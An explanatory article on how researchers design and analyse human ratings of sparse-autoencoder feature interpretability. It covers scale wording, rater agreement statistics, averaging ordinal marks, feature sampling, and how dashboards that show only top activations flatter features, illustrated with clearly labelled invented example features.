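# Human Ratings of Feature Interpretability: Scales, Rater Agreement and Author Bias

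## What raters are asked to judge, and why people are still asked

Human ratings of feature interpretability are judgements, usually on a scale of a few points, of how clearly a person can see a meaning in one small part of a neural network. They come from interpretability research, which studies what happens inside systems such as large language models. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers called activations. These numbers have no labels. A feature is a unit or direction inside the network that researchers examine for meaning by collecting the inputs on which its activation is high and looking for something those inputs share.

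A network's neurons often make poor features. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), published in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to a mix of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. They instead used a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to reconstruct a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of many. Features learned by an SAE are also called latents. One SAE can have thousands or millions of latents, and training doesn't label any of them, so someone has to examine them to work out what they represent.

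### One invented feature

Consider an invented latent, the citation feature. Every detail of it is fiction, the numbers included. It belongs to an SAE with 16,000 latents, and in a sample of two million tokens it is active on about 900, with values up to 12. A feature's activating examples are the inputs on which it is active. For the citation feature the strongest ones read like this, with the most active tokens in bold:

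- the panel relied on Harmon v. Tilley, 388 **F.2d** 614, and reversed
- under Dunmore v. Pryce, 212 **F.3d** 95, the burden shifts to the
- see Okafor v. Lindqvist, 71 **F. Supp.** 340 (denying the motion)

The bold abbreviations stand for series of American law reports. Raters see such snippets on a dashboard, a page about one feature that shows activating examples, highlighted tokens and sometimes effects on the output. The dashboards of Bricken and colleagues also list the tokens a feature makes more likely and show how the model's predictions change when researchers switch the feature off. An explanation is a short written statement of what a feature responds to, which for the citation feature might be "citations of court decisions".

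*From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a real latent of this kind in layer 24 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. The latent activates on legal citations, and turning it up makes the model more likely to produce words such as "Code", "amended" and "statutes". The public dashboard site Neuronpedia already listed the explanation "Legislative codes and statutes" for it.

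### Four questions under one name

Researchers who ask whether a feature is interpretable may have any of four questions in mind:

- Pattern: do the activating examples share something that a person can see?
- Fit: does a given explanation describe those examples?
- Prediction: can somebody who has only the explanation tell which new texts will activate the feature?
- Effect: does the feature change the model's output in the way somebody claims?

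The citation feature does very well on pattern, because anyone who has seen a court judgment will spot what the snippets share within seconds. The explanation "citations of court decisions" also fits every snippet. Other explanations would fit less well. "Legal writing" is true of all the snippets but far too broad, and "names of people in lawsuits" doesn't describe the highlighted tokens, which come after the names. A low mark for fit can therefore be the fault of whoever wrote the explanation.

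Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, object to the explanation step for roughly this reason. They call a latent interpretable if a person can intuitively understand its meaning and so tell activating examples from non-activating ones, even if no one can put that meaning into a sentence. They want to measure the pattern in the examples separately from any explanation of it, because otherwise the score also depends on the choice of prompt and explaining model.

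The citation feature looks worse when a reader uses its explanation to predict where it will be active. Of twenty new snippets (invented, like the rest), ten contain a court citation. The feature is active on only six of those ten, because it misses short forms such as "Pryce, at 97". It is also active on four of the other ten, all of them references to chemistry journals, which have the same format as a court citation (number, abbreviated title, number). A reader who trusts the explanation gets twelve of the twenty right, compared with about ten by tossing a coin.

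In their case studies, Bricken and colleagues distinguished two ways that prediction can fail. A feature is specific if the supposed context is usually present when the feature is active, and sensitive if the feature is usually active when the context is present. Their Arabic-script latent is fairly specific. Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active, and 98% of those on which it was strongly active. The latent was not fully sensitive, since in a random sample it missed five occurrences of the Arabic definite article. Another latent was active in exactly those places.

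Language models now make these predictions in bulk. In SAEBench, a widely used set of tests for SAEs, a model drafts a description of a latent from examples, then predicts which sequences in a held-out set activate it. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) defines the score as the share of predictions that are correct. A low score could therefore come from a latent that is hard to interpret or from a poor description.

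Judging a feature's effect requires an experiment on the model. Suppose someone notes on the citation feature's dashboard that the feature makes the model write legal prose. A researcher multiplies the feature's activation and lets the model continue a sentence. The model becomes more likely to put a year in brackets but no more likely to write "plaintiff" or "court". The note is wrong, even though the pattern is clear and the explanation fits the snippets.

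Mismatches between input and output seem to be common. Liu and colleagues took 215 latents with well-supported descriptions of both their inputs and their outputs, and in 70.7% of them the two descriptions did not mean the same thing. Most of these mismatches had a traceable link. For example, one latent activates on tourism and promotes the names of destinations like Malibu and Kauai. A few had no such link, such as a latent that activates on "progress" and promotes British forms like "whilst" and "enquiry". The percentage is approximate, because a language model sorted the cases, with review by the authors, and two human raters who applied the same categories to a sample agreed on only 70% of it. All the latents came from five layers of one small model.

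*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite case, a latent that made the model write words related to reputation but had no simple description in terms of inputs. A rater who saw only its activating examples might well have called it uninterpretable.

Bricken and colleagues used a rubric that covered the rater's confidence in an explanation, its consistency with the activations, its consistency with the output effects, and its specificity, but their headline results were total scores. Liu and colleagues had raters score input fit, output fit and the plausibility of the link between them separately, each from 1 to 5. Separate scores are easier to use because an average can hide large differences between criteria. If the citation feature scored 5 for pattern, 5 for fit, 2 for prediction and 1 for effect,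 its average would be 3.25, and a reader who saw only that average could not distinguish it from a feature with middling scores on everything.

### How raters can agree and still be wrong

Reliability is the degree to which different raters give the same feature the same rating. Validity is the degree to which the rating measures what the researchers say it measures. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) tests the consistency of automated scores and treats reliability as a precondition for any claim of validity. The same reasoning applies to human ratings. If one rater gives the citation feature a 5 and another gives it a 2 on the same question, and their ratings are reversed on the next feature for no visible reason, the ratings depend mostly on who gave them.

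Reliable ratings can still be invalid, because validity depends on the claim a rating is used to support. Suppose three raters study the ten snippets that activate the citation feature most strongly, then rate the claim "this feature responds to citations of court decisions, and to little else". All three give it a 5, but the claim is false because the feature also activates on chemistry references, none of which were among the ten. Adding more raters would not help if they all read the same ten snippets. The same three 5s would have been correct answers to the pattern question, since the ten snippets do share a pattern.

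Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured one version of this gap. They had a language model write ten new texts similar to each latent's activating examples, and counted how many activated the latent. Among 1,347 latents with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check whether the new texts were bad imitations, they had people judge 102 texts without knowing where each came from. People called 79% of the texts that had failed to activate a latent "indistinguishable" from its real activating examples, against 83% for further real examples, so latents were inactive even on texts that people thought fit the pattern.

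Eighty-two out of 1,347 is about 6%. Tian and colleagues started from 10,000 latents and kept only the 2,061 that were active often enough and still activated on shortened text. They note that this filter may favour simpler latents, so the share among all latents could well be different.

Another threat to validity is that a feature may respond to something that often occurs with the supposed concept, rather than to the concept itself. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) test for this in image models in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*. A latent that is active on pictures of birds with striped bellies might depend on the stripes, or on a background common in pictures of such birds. They built pairs of images that differ in exactly one attribute, for example by changing a plain belly to a striped one, and checked whether the latents they had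 matched to that attribute switched on or off as expected. The citation feature could be checked in the same way, by replacing "F.2d" with the abbreviation of a chemistry journal and keeping the rest of the sentence the same. If the activation stays high, the feature does not depend on the reference being to a court decision, even if ten legal snippets suggest that it does.

### Why people still do the rating

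People can't read a million dashboards, but in 2024 Paulo and colleagues put the cost of having a language model write explanations for a million latents at about $200. Automated explanation and scoring have since become the normal way to compare SAEs. People are still asked for ratings because human judgments justify the automated scores. Paulo and Belrose call human evaluation the "gold standard" and treat a model's verdicts as valid only to the extent that they correlate strongly with people's. Klotz and colleagues still use the phrase in 2026, though they save labour by using existing human annotations instead of collecting new ratings.

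To justify asking people, researchers run a small study in which people and a model judge the same features. In a 2024 study by Paulo and colleagues, people rated how well 81 explanations matched about 700 snippets, on a scale from 1 to 4. The researchers then compared the human ranking with the rankings from five automated scores, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. Fuzzing, in which a model judges whether the right tokens are highlighted, reached 0.69. Simulation, in which a model predicts activation token by token, reached 0.60, and detection, in which it picks out whole activating snippets, reached 0.59. The other two scores reached 0.34 and 0.32. Without the human ratings, the researchers would have had little basis for saying which of the five scores came closest to what people mean by a good explanation.

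Newer studies follow the same plan with stronger models. In *C²R* (2026), a paper on a training method for SAEs, three recruited annotators repeated the explain-and-predict task on 30 latents. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini matched them 97.3% of the time, but the resulting human and model scores correlated at only 0.74. This can happen if most snippets are easy, because a person and a model will then agree on nearly all of them and may still differ on how good a given latent is. Liu and colleagues report that their model judge correlated at 0.809 and 0.777 with two human raters on 40 latents. They chose those 40 to span low, middle and high scores, which tests the whole scale fairly but also tends to raise the correlation. A second model scored the full set of 250 latents, and its scores correlated with the first model's at 0.649.

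A great many automated scores rest on a few dozen human-rated features, and the automated scores can themselves be unreliable. Van der Ben and colleagues scored the same latents repeatedly, changing only the random draw of activating examples. The intraclass correlation, roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between latents, was 0.35 or lower for all four kinds of score they tried, on both models. Anything under 0.5 counts as poor. Tian and colleagues add that latents with high sensitivity and low automated scores mostly looked interpretable when they inspected them, and they attribute the low scores to noise. These results don't prove that people would be steadier, because van der Ben and colleagues had no human raters, and a person shown a fresh draw of snippets might also change their mind.

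The human studies have three recurring problems, and a sound study has to solve all of them. First, the scales are vague. On the four-point scale from 2024, one option was an explanation "vaguely related to the text" and the next was an incomplete explanation, and two sensible people could draw the line between them in different places. Second, there are few raters, so one person's habits can change the result. Bricken and colleagues used one rater, Liu and colleagues used two, and *C²R* used three. Third, authors often judge their own work. The single rater in the 2023 study was blinded but was also one of its authors, and Paulo and Belrose did the human part of their experiment themselves.

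## Writing the rating scale

A rating scale is vague when two people can see the same thing in a feature and still rate it differently. The remedy is mostly better wording. Researchers have tried scales ranging from a bare number out of 100 to rubrics with a sentence describing each point, and their results give some idea of what goes wrong.

### From a hundred points to four

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) had people rate features of Pythia-70M, a very small language model. For each feature, the rater saw the tokens on which it was most active, the tokens whose probability changed most when the researchers switched it off, and a series of snippets with the active tokens shaded blue. The rater then described the feature and scored it from 0 to 100 for interpretability and for semantic complexity. Marks and colleagues call their raters crowdworkers, but they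 recruited them from the ARENA Slack channel, whose members are machine learning researchers interested in AI safety. The researchers concede that a random sample of people would probably have varied more.

The study compared SAE latents with neurons. Some came from a random draw and some from circuits, which are sets of features that together produce one behaviour of the model. One circuit makes verbs agree with their subjects, and the other guesses a person's profession from a biography. From each circuit the researchers took the 30 features with the largest estimated effect. The mean interpretability marks were:

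| Where the features came from | Neurons | SAE latents |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 32.6 | 52.8 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 30.2 | 62.3 |
| Profession from biography | 36.0 | 81.5 |

Latents scored at least 20 points higher than neurons in every row, and loose wording is unlikely to explain a gap that large. It's much harder to say what an individual score such as 62 means. Nobody can write a separate definition for each of 101 points, so one rater's 60 may be another's 75. The dashboard also showed both inputs and output effects, and we can't tell from a single interpretability score which of the two the rater had in mind.

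Marks and colleagues noticed that raters' written descriptions tended to name a topic, such as "text about politics", and miss grammar, such as "plural nouns". Many latents in the agreement circuit respond to grammatical number or verb forms, while those in the profession circuit respond to content such as gendered pronouns, women's names and words about nursing. Raters who look for topics will find the profession latents easier to describe, so this habit could explain part of the gap between the two circuits (62.3 and 81.5). Marks and colleagues suggest testing other versions of the instructions.

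A more recent study uses far fewer points and gives each one a meaning. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, compared three ways of generating images that activate a feature, using 100 latents from the image model DINOv3. MACO adjusts the pixels directly, DiffExplainer searches for a prompt to give an image generator, and the researchers' own method, EnergyDPS, steers an image generator by the activation of the feature itself. Raters saw four images in a grid, without the name of the method. They wrote a short description of what the images shared, then chose a mark:

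- 1: the shared concept "cannot really be seen", or the images are too unclear to help
- 2: there is "only a weak or vague hint of a shared concept"
- 3: the concept is "reasonably visible and supported by useful visual evidence"
- 4: the concept is "very clear and strongly supported by visually informative images"

Four people and two AI models used this rubric. The four people's mean marks were far apart:

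| Method | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 | Rater 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MACO | 2.77 | 1.97 | 1.02 | 2.31 |
| DiffExplainer | 1.77 | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.31 |
| EnergyDPS | 2.90 | 2.31 | 3.57 | 2.73 |

Rater 3 gave the MACO grids almost all 1s, while rater 1 averaged 2.77 on the same method. One likely reason is that the rubric combines two questions, how clear the shared concept is and how informative the images are. MACO images often contain fine, noisy artefacts. If a wing is visible through the noise, a rater could justify a 3 for the concept or a 1 for the images. Zhou and colleagues insist that interpretability is not the same as realism, but their wording lets image quality affect the score, which probably helps a method designed to produce natural-looking images. All four raters put EnergyDPS first but disagreed about which method came second.

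### Adding marks up or keeping them apart

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues instead added up points for the four criteria in their rubric. This method makes the rater consider every kind of evidence, but one criterion, confidence, concerns the rater rather than the feature or its explanation. A cautious rater and a bold one could agree on everything they saw and still give different totals. The study had only one rater, so we can't tell from its results how much this affected the scores.

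Liu and colleagues kept their three five-point scales separate and measured rater agreement on one of them, the plausibility of the proposed link between a feature's inputs and its outputs. The two raters, both researchers with SAE experience, could not see each other's ratings or the automated score. Their quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.841. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance level. The quadratic-weighted version gives partial credit when ratings are close. On a five-point scale, a one-point difference counts as a sixteenth of the largest possible disagreement, and a two-point difference counts as a quarter.

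The same two raters were within one point of each other on 92.5% of the 40 features. Two people choosing uniformly at random among five points would be that close 52% of the time, so the result is well above chance. The same result would be less impressive on a shorter scale, because random choosers would be within one point 63% of the time on four points and 78% on three. The deliberate spread of scores among the 40 features also makes a high kappa easier to reach. The paper doesn't report agreement for the other two scales, input fit and output fit, which are closer to what raters judge in most studies.

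The paper doesn't give a wording for each point on the scale used in its human study, but it does print the rubric for its model judge. A 1 means there is no supported relation between inputs and outputs, a 2 that the evidence contradicts the proposed relation, and a 3 that the relation is plausible but weakly grounded. A 4 requires representative evidence from both sides, and a 5 requires the relation to be strongly supported, specific and free of obvious contradictions. The upper half works well because each mark describes a state of the evidence. The bottom two marks are arguably in the wrong order, since a contradicted claim seems worse than an unsupported one. Two careful raters could agree about the evidence but give different scores because one of them swapped the 1 and the 2.

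### A model scale from 1 to 5

The scale below is for the pattern question and assumes a dashboard with ten activating examples and highlighted tokens. The rater works in this order:

1. Write down the pattern in at most fifteen words, or write "none".
2. Decide whether the description is narrow or broad. A narrow description would let somebody else find the highlighted tokens in a clean copy of the snippet. A broad description covers only the topic, style or language of the snippet as a whole.
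3. Count how many of the ten examples fit. For a narrow description, the highlighted tokens have to fit. For a broad one, it's enough that the snippet does.
4. Choose the mark from the table.

| Mark | Is a pattern discernible? |
|---|---|
| 5, clear | A narrow description fits 9 or 10 examples |
| 4, mostly clear | A narrow description fits 7 or 8 |
| 3, partial | A narrow description fits 5 or 6, or a broad one fits 9 or 10 |
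| 2, faint | A narrow description fits 3 or 4, or a broad one fits 5 to 8 |
| 1, none | No description fits that many |
| Cannot tell | The rater is unable to understand three or more of the examples, and says why |

Two further rules cover cases where raters would otherwise disagree. If several descriptions are possible, the rater uses the one that earns the highest mark. A description may not join two unrelated patterns with "or". The rater records a second pattern in a separate box, with its own count.

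The proposed cut-offs are untested, so a study should try them on a few spare features first. A dashboard with twenty examples would need different cut-offs. The citation feature from the previous section would get a 5, because "the abbreviation of the law report in a court citation" is narrow and fits every snippet.

### Three invented features

These three features are harder to mark. All of them, with their snippets and counts, are fiction.

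The participle feature has seven snippets from recipes and three from elsewhere. In eight of the ten, the highlighted token is a past participle in front of a noun:

- add the **chopped** onions and stir
- a tin of **drained** beans
- she found a **locked** drawer

In the other two, the highlighted tokens are "oven" and "minutes". A rater who reads for topic writes "cooking", which is broad and fits seven, and so gives a 2. A rater who looks at the highlighted tokens writes "past participle before a noun", which is narrow and fits eight, and so gives a 4. The first rater makes the error that Marks and colleagues noticed. Step 2 should catch much of this error, because nobody can use "cooking" to find "chopped" in a clean copy. If the raters still disagree, their descriptions show why.

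The weekday-and-bracket feature is highlighted on a weekday name in six snippets and on a closing bracket in code in the other four. Both patterns are obvious, but without a rule, two raters who saw them both would give different scores. One would give a 5 because every example makes sense, and the other would give a 2 because the feature has no single meaning. Under the model scale, the mark is 3 because the better single pattern fits six snippets. The rater writes "closing bracket in code, 4 of 10" in the box for a second pattern.

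A feature with two patterns gets a 3, even though the question is only whether a pattern is discernible. If it could get a 5, a patient rater could keep adding "or" until every example fitted, and even the mixed neuron that Bricken and colleagues describe would be rated perfectly clear. The separate box lets researchers count double patterns if they want to. It also distinguishes these features from those that get a 3 because six examples are good and four look like noise.

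The semicolon feature is highlighted on a semicolon in all ten snippets, which come from novels, contracts and computer code. The description is narrow and fits all ten, so the rating is 5. Many raters will want to give a lower rating because the pattern is dull, so the instructions should include a warning not to mark a feature down for that.

Whether a pattern is worth finding is also a fair question, and it matters a great deal in some studies. *fmxcoders* (Demou, Koromilas and colleagues, 2026) studies crosscoders, which are related to SAEs but read several layers of a model at once. It distinguishes latents that detect concepts, such as US states, from latents that respond to surface patterns, such as digits or punctuation, and treats a large share of surface patterns as a failure of the training method. A study with that aim needs a second question, for example "Is the pattern about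 meaning, grammar or a particular token?" The complexity mark that Marks and colleagues collected serves a similar purpose. With only one scale, some raters will take points off for triviality and others won't, and nobody will be able to separate the two groups afterwards.

### Reasons for the design

Five points are about as many as the evidence can support, because ten examples allow only eleven possible counts and a rater can't reliably see finer differences. A scale with far fewer points groups dissimilar features together. In the 2024 study of Gated SAEs (a variant of the SAE), which used the labels Yes, Maybe and No, "Maybe" has to cover both a feature with one stray example and a feature with only a faint hint of a theme.

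The midpoint needs a definition more than any other mark. Without one, a 3 may mean that half the examples fit, that the pattern is clear but broad, that the rater is unsure, or that the rater is tired. The model scale allows only the first two meanings. A four-point scale like the one in the EnergyDPS study avoids the problem by having no midpoint, but then a feature with five good examples out of ten has no natural place, and raters will round it up or down depending on their temperament.

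"Cannot tell" describes the rater, so it should be an option outside the scale. Suppose a feature is active on Finnish tax law and the rater reads no Finnish. A 1 would be wrong because there may be an excellent pattern, and a 3 would report a moderate pattern that the rater hasn't seen. The EnergyDPS rubric makes this mistake by giving its lowest mark both to images with no shared concept and to images too unclear to judge. The analysis should treat "cannot tell" as a missing rating, which Krippendorff's alpha, the agreement statistic used later, can handle along with ordered categories. The study should still report the number of "cannot tell" answers for each method, because a method that produces many unreadable examples will look better than it is if the researchers drop them without comment.

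Each scale should measure one thing. To study how well an explanation fits a feature, researchers can show raters the explanation instead of asking for a description, and keep the same counts. To study the feature's effects, they need a different dashboard with evidence about outputs. Raters take longer to complete three short scales than one, but with a single overall rating, each rater has to decide how much weight to give each part.

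Raters write the description before giving the mark because it commits them to something that others can check. Two raters may both give a 4, one for "past participles" and the other for "things done to food", and they would seem to agree perfectly if only their marks were compared. To test for this kind of disagreement, Zhou and colleagues turned the descriptions into lists of numbers with CLIP, a model that places texts with similar meanings close together, and measured how widely each feature's descriptions were scattered. The scatter was smallest for EnergyDPS, at 0.2505, against 0.2643 for DiffExplainer and 0.2917 for MACO. These differences are small, and descriptions with a higher mark had more weight in the calculation, so the measure isn't independent of the marks. Reading the descriptions side by side is slower but more informative when there are only a few dozen features.

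None of these studies compared ratings made with and without a written description. So it is a reasonable guess that describing a feature before rating it improves the ratings, and a pilot study could easily test this.

### Do fewer categories raise agreement?

When raters disagree, a common suggestion is to give them fewer options, because people who can't agree between a 3 and a 4 might still agree between good and bad. Merging categories after the ratings are in can only raise the share of identical ratings or leave it unchanged. But agreement by chance rises too, so it is more useful to measure the agreement that remains after subtracting chance.

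A large test comes from outside AI research. Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, studied the written reasons that people gave for their predictions in a forecasting tournament. Other forecasters rated how useful these reasons were, from 1, "Not at all useful", to 5, "Extremely Useful", with a training checklist as the standard. The researchers took 850 pairs of raters who had at least 100 texts in common, calculated agreement on the original scale, and then merged the categories in two stages:

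| Categories | Mean kappa | Mean correlation between raters |
|---|---|---|
| Five | .24 | .33 |
| Three (1–2, 3, 4–5) | .20 | .26 |
| Two (1–3, 4–5) | .12 | .15 |

Agreement fell at each stage on both measures. With two categories, the raters gave the same answer 68.6% of the time, but kappa was only .12, which implies that they would have agreed roughly 64% of the time by chance.

A small invented example shows how merging can do this. Two raters mark ten features on a five-point scale. They agree exactly on six of them, to which they give 1, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. On each of the other four, one rater gives a 3 and the other a 4, and each rater is the higher one twice. They never differ by more than a point, and the quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.88. Ordinary kappa, which gives no credit for near misses, is 0.47. The same ordinary kappa after merging depends on where the line goes:

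| Categories in the invented example | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Five | 60% | 0.47 |
| Three (1–2, 3, 4–5) | 60% | 0.39 |
| Two (1–3, 4–5) | 60% | 0.17 |
| Two (1–2, 3–5) | 100% | 1.00 |

Splitting the ratings between 3 and 4 turns every small disagreement into a complete one and discards the raters' agreement about which features are very poor. Splitting the same ratings between 2 and 3 removes all the disagreements. Researchers who choose the cutoff after seeing the data can therefore get almost any level of agreement they like, so they should choose it beforehand.

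Merging scale points doesn't always do much harm to agreement. When Liu and colleagues reduced their plausibility marks to pass or fail, with 4 as the pass mark, the two raters agreed on 92.5% of the features. Kappa was 0.826, close to the 0.841 for the full scale, though the full-scale figure includes credit for near misses and the pass-or-fail figure doesn't. Karvetski and colleagues also had two language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, score the texts for sixty patterns of reasoning, each from 0 to 2. Merging the 1s and 2s lowered the models' kappa only from .59 to .56.

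The forecasting result is limited evidence about feature ratings. Forecasters were judging arguments, and their marks were merged into two categories only afterward. Raters who know from the start that they have only two options may think more carefully about the boundary. A study that gave half its raters a five-point scale and the other half a two-point scale would give better evidence. Until someone runs one, it seems safer to use five points, because researchers can merge them later but can't recover distinctions that raters never made.

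In the forecasting study, the wording of the scale is a more likely cause of disagreement than the number of points. "Useful" is open to interpretation, even with a checklist, and raters seem to have judged it partly by length. Their average marks correlated at .62 with the square root of a text's word count, but length had almost no correlation with the accuracy of the forecast (−.03), and the marks themselves correlated with accuracy at only .07. Raters of feature dashboards could be swayed in similar ways, such as by snippets that are pleasant to read or images that look like photographs. These qualities have less influence on a rater who has to count examples.

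### When an average is fair

Ratings are ordinal, which means that a 4 is better than a 3, but the step from 3 to 4 may not be as big as the step from 1 to 2. Averaging treats all the steps as equal. Researchers routinely average ratings anyway, often without harm, but the results can be misleading.

Suppose method A produces twenty features that all get a 3, and method B produces nine 1s and eleven 5s (invented numbers). The averages are 3.0 and 3.2, so B seems better. But if a 5 is really only half a step above a 4, B's average drops to 2.9, below A's. Ranking B higher therefore assumes that the points on the scale are evenly spaced, which nobody has checked.

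Comparing the share of features rated at least 2, at least 3, at least 4, and 5 shows whether the ranking of the methods depends on how the scale points are spaced. If one method is ahead or level at every cut, and ahead at one or more, its average will be higher whatever the spacing, and reporting the average is harmless. In the invented example, neither method leads at every cut. All of A's features are rated at least 3, compared with 55% of B's, but none of A's are rated 4 or higher. An accurate summary is that B produces more very clear features and more very unclear ones.

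Treating the points on a scale as evenly spaced is easier to defend when the anchors are based on counts. On the model scale, each step from 2 to 5 adds two examples, provided the description is narrow. The argument is slightly weaker because there are two ways to get a 3. A study that relies heavily on averages could record the raw count out of ten and average that instead.

Shares are often easier to understand than averages. In a side test, Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5.4 score EnergyDPS images for 100 latents and 100 neurons. The latents averaged 2.90 on the four-point scale and the neurons 2.24, a difference that looks modest. If a 3 or a 4 counts as success, the success rate was 74% for latents and 28% for neurons.

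Averaging over raters is also a problem because some are stricter than others. Constant differences in strictness cancel out if every rater marks every method, but if one rater marks mostly method A and another mostly method B, the average may reflect differences between the raters rather than the methods. Even when every rater marks every method, one person can account for most of a difference. In the EnergyDPS study, the simple average of the four human raters' means puts EnergyDPS ahead of MACO by 0.86 points. EnergyDPS still leads without rater 3, but only by 0.30 points, so most of the original lead came from that rater's low ratings of the MACO images.

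In the study by Zhou and colleagues, the summary figures for human raters also differ from the simple averages of the four people's means. The summary figures are 1.92 for MACO, 1.95 for DiffExplainer and 2.92 for EnergyDPS, while the simple averages are 2.02, 1.79 and 2.88. Unequal numbers of ratings per person might explain the difference, which reverses the order of the two weaker methods. Readers could notice it only because the paper reports each rater's results separately. Liu and colleagues never pooled their two raters, and compared the automated score with each person in turn. With a panel of two to seven people, a table with one column per rater takes up very little space and should appear next to any average.

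## Choosing features, raters and the evidence they see

A well-worded scale can't make up for researchers picking the features by hand or showing raters only the clearest examples. Most of these choices are hard to undo after the ratings are collected, so it helps to make them in order, starting with what the study will count.

### Which features belong in the count

A claim such as "80% of the features are interpretable" depends on which features are in the denominator. Some latents in a trained SAE never or hardly ever activate. Researchers call these latents dead, and raters can't judge a latent whose dashboard is empty. Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, treated a latent as dead if it didn't activate at least once in 100,000 inputs, and left dead latents out of their percentages. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and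 colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, set the threshold at one token in ten million.

A study can reasonably leave out dead latents if it reports how many there were. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) lists one SAE with 196,608 latents, of which only 1.06%, or about 2,100, were alive. In this extreme case, a rater could find most of the live latents clear even though about 99% of the SAE's latents were dead.

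Stricter filters change the population of latents less obviously. Tian and colleagues removed rare latents and those that stopped activating on shortened text, which excluded 51% of latents in SAEs with 65,000 latents and 79% in SAEs with a million. If this filter favours simple latents, comparing the remaining latents across the two sizes means comparing about the simplest half of one population with the simplest fifth of the other.

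The right way to sample features also depends on whether the claim is about the features or about their activity. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) studied transcoders, which are like SAEs but learn to imitate what a layer computes, and found that some of their features were near copies of single neurons. In the late layers of the smallest Gemma model tested, these near copies made up 5.9% of the features but 57.9% of the activations. A uniform random draw of 30 features would therefore contain about two of them, while a draw weighted by how often each feature is active would contain about 17.

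If rare and common features might differ, researchers can divide the population by frequency and sample equally from each part. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) does this with 25 features per type of SAE, spread over the four quarters of each type's frequency range, though its judges were language models. Researchers should sample randomly within each part and record the random seed, because a non-random choice can greatly affect the ratings. Marks and colleagues, for example, got far higher ratings for latents from the profession circuit than for randomly drawn ones.

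### How much thirty features can tell

Thirty is a common sample size. Kissane and colleagues inspected 30 live latents from each of their SAEs, and in two layers of GPT-2 Small, an early language model from OpenAI, they judged 80% interpretable, which is 24 of 30. For a share *p* of *n* features, the 95% Wilson interval runs between

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96.

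For 30 features with 80% judged interpretable, the formula gives an interval of about 63% to 90%. Kissane and colleagues used the more cautious Clopper–Pearson method and got 61.4% to 92.3%. By either method, the true share in that layer could be less than two-thirds or as high as nine-tenths. In another layer they judged 60% interpretable, with an interval of 40.6% to 77.3%. The 20-point gap between the layers comes from six features and could well be due to chance.

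Quadrupling the sample to 120 features would roughly halve the interval's width, giving a range of 72% to 86%. Such an interval accounts only for chance variation in which features are sampled, not for raters being too generous or too strict.

### Why the strongest examples flatter a feature

Dashboards usually open with the examples on which the feature is most active, and those tend to be its cleanest. Suppose the activations of the citation feature, the invented latent from the first section, break down like this (all numbers invented):

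| Activation | Times active | Of which court citations |
|---|---|---|
| 9 to 12 | 30 | 30 (100%) |
| 6 to 9 | 90 | 84 (93%) |
| 3 to 6 | 230 | 170 (74%) |
| 0 to 3 | 550 | 256 (47%) |
| All | 900 | 540 (60%) |

A rater who sees the ten strongest examples, all court citations, gives the feature a 5 on the model scale from the previous section. The same rater would probably give it a 4 if the researchers drew equally from the four bands, because about 78% of the examples would fit. If they sorted all 900 activations by strength and drew one example from each tenth, about six of the ten would fit, and the mark would fall to 3.

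The second and third methods are easy to confuse because both seem to cover the whole range. Bands of equal width greatly overrepresent strong activations, which are rare. A forum post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, makes this criticism of Anthropic's dashboards, which sampled from such bands, and proposes printing each band's share of activations beside it. On the citation feature's dashboard, the top band would be labeled "3% of activations".

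One reasonable argument for favouring strong activations is that they influence the model's output more, while weak ones may be little more than noise. Kissane and colleagues accept this argument, and their case study fits it. One of their latents predicts "board" when "black" recurs after an earlier phrase such as "blackboard". It was highly specific except at its weakest activations, where false positives appeared, though they suspected that some of these were looser cases of the same pattern that their automatic check had missed. A compromise is to draw examples with probability proportional to their activation. About 73% of the citation feature's examples would then fit, taking the middle of each band as its activation.

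Showing only top examples can also distort a comparison, because it helps some kinds of feature more than others. Shabalin and Piotrowski used an automated sorting test, which measures how easy it is to tell one feature's examples from another's. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features on the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when the examples came from across the activation range. They ran no systematic human evaluation, but human raters who see only the top of the range would probably miss much of the same difference.

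Zhou and colleagues argue that examples chosen by a threshold, such as "everything above half the maximum", tend to sit just above the cut-off, so moving it slightly replaces many of them and may change what the feature seems to mean. They support this with a proof and a small simulation, but did not test it with raters.

A dashboard can use both kinds of evidence. One panel shows the ten strongest examples, and the rater writes a description from those. A second panel shows ten more, one from each tenth of the activations, and the rater counts how many fit the description. A description that is true only of the strongest examples will get a low count. The second panel should exclude anything in the first, and near-identical snippets should appear only once, since ten copies of the same website footer give the rater no more evidence than one.

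Snippets also have to be long enough to contain the pattern. The "board" latent activates on the second "black", and a rater who can't see the earlier "blackboard" can't work out why. Kissane and colleagues dealt with this by also marking the earlier tokens that contributed most to the activation. A simple check is to run each shortened snippet through the model again and see whether the feature still activates.

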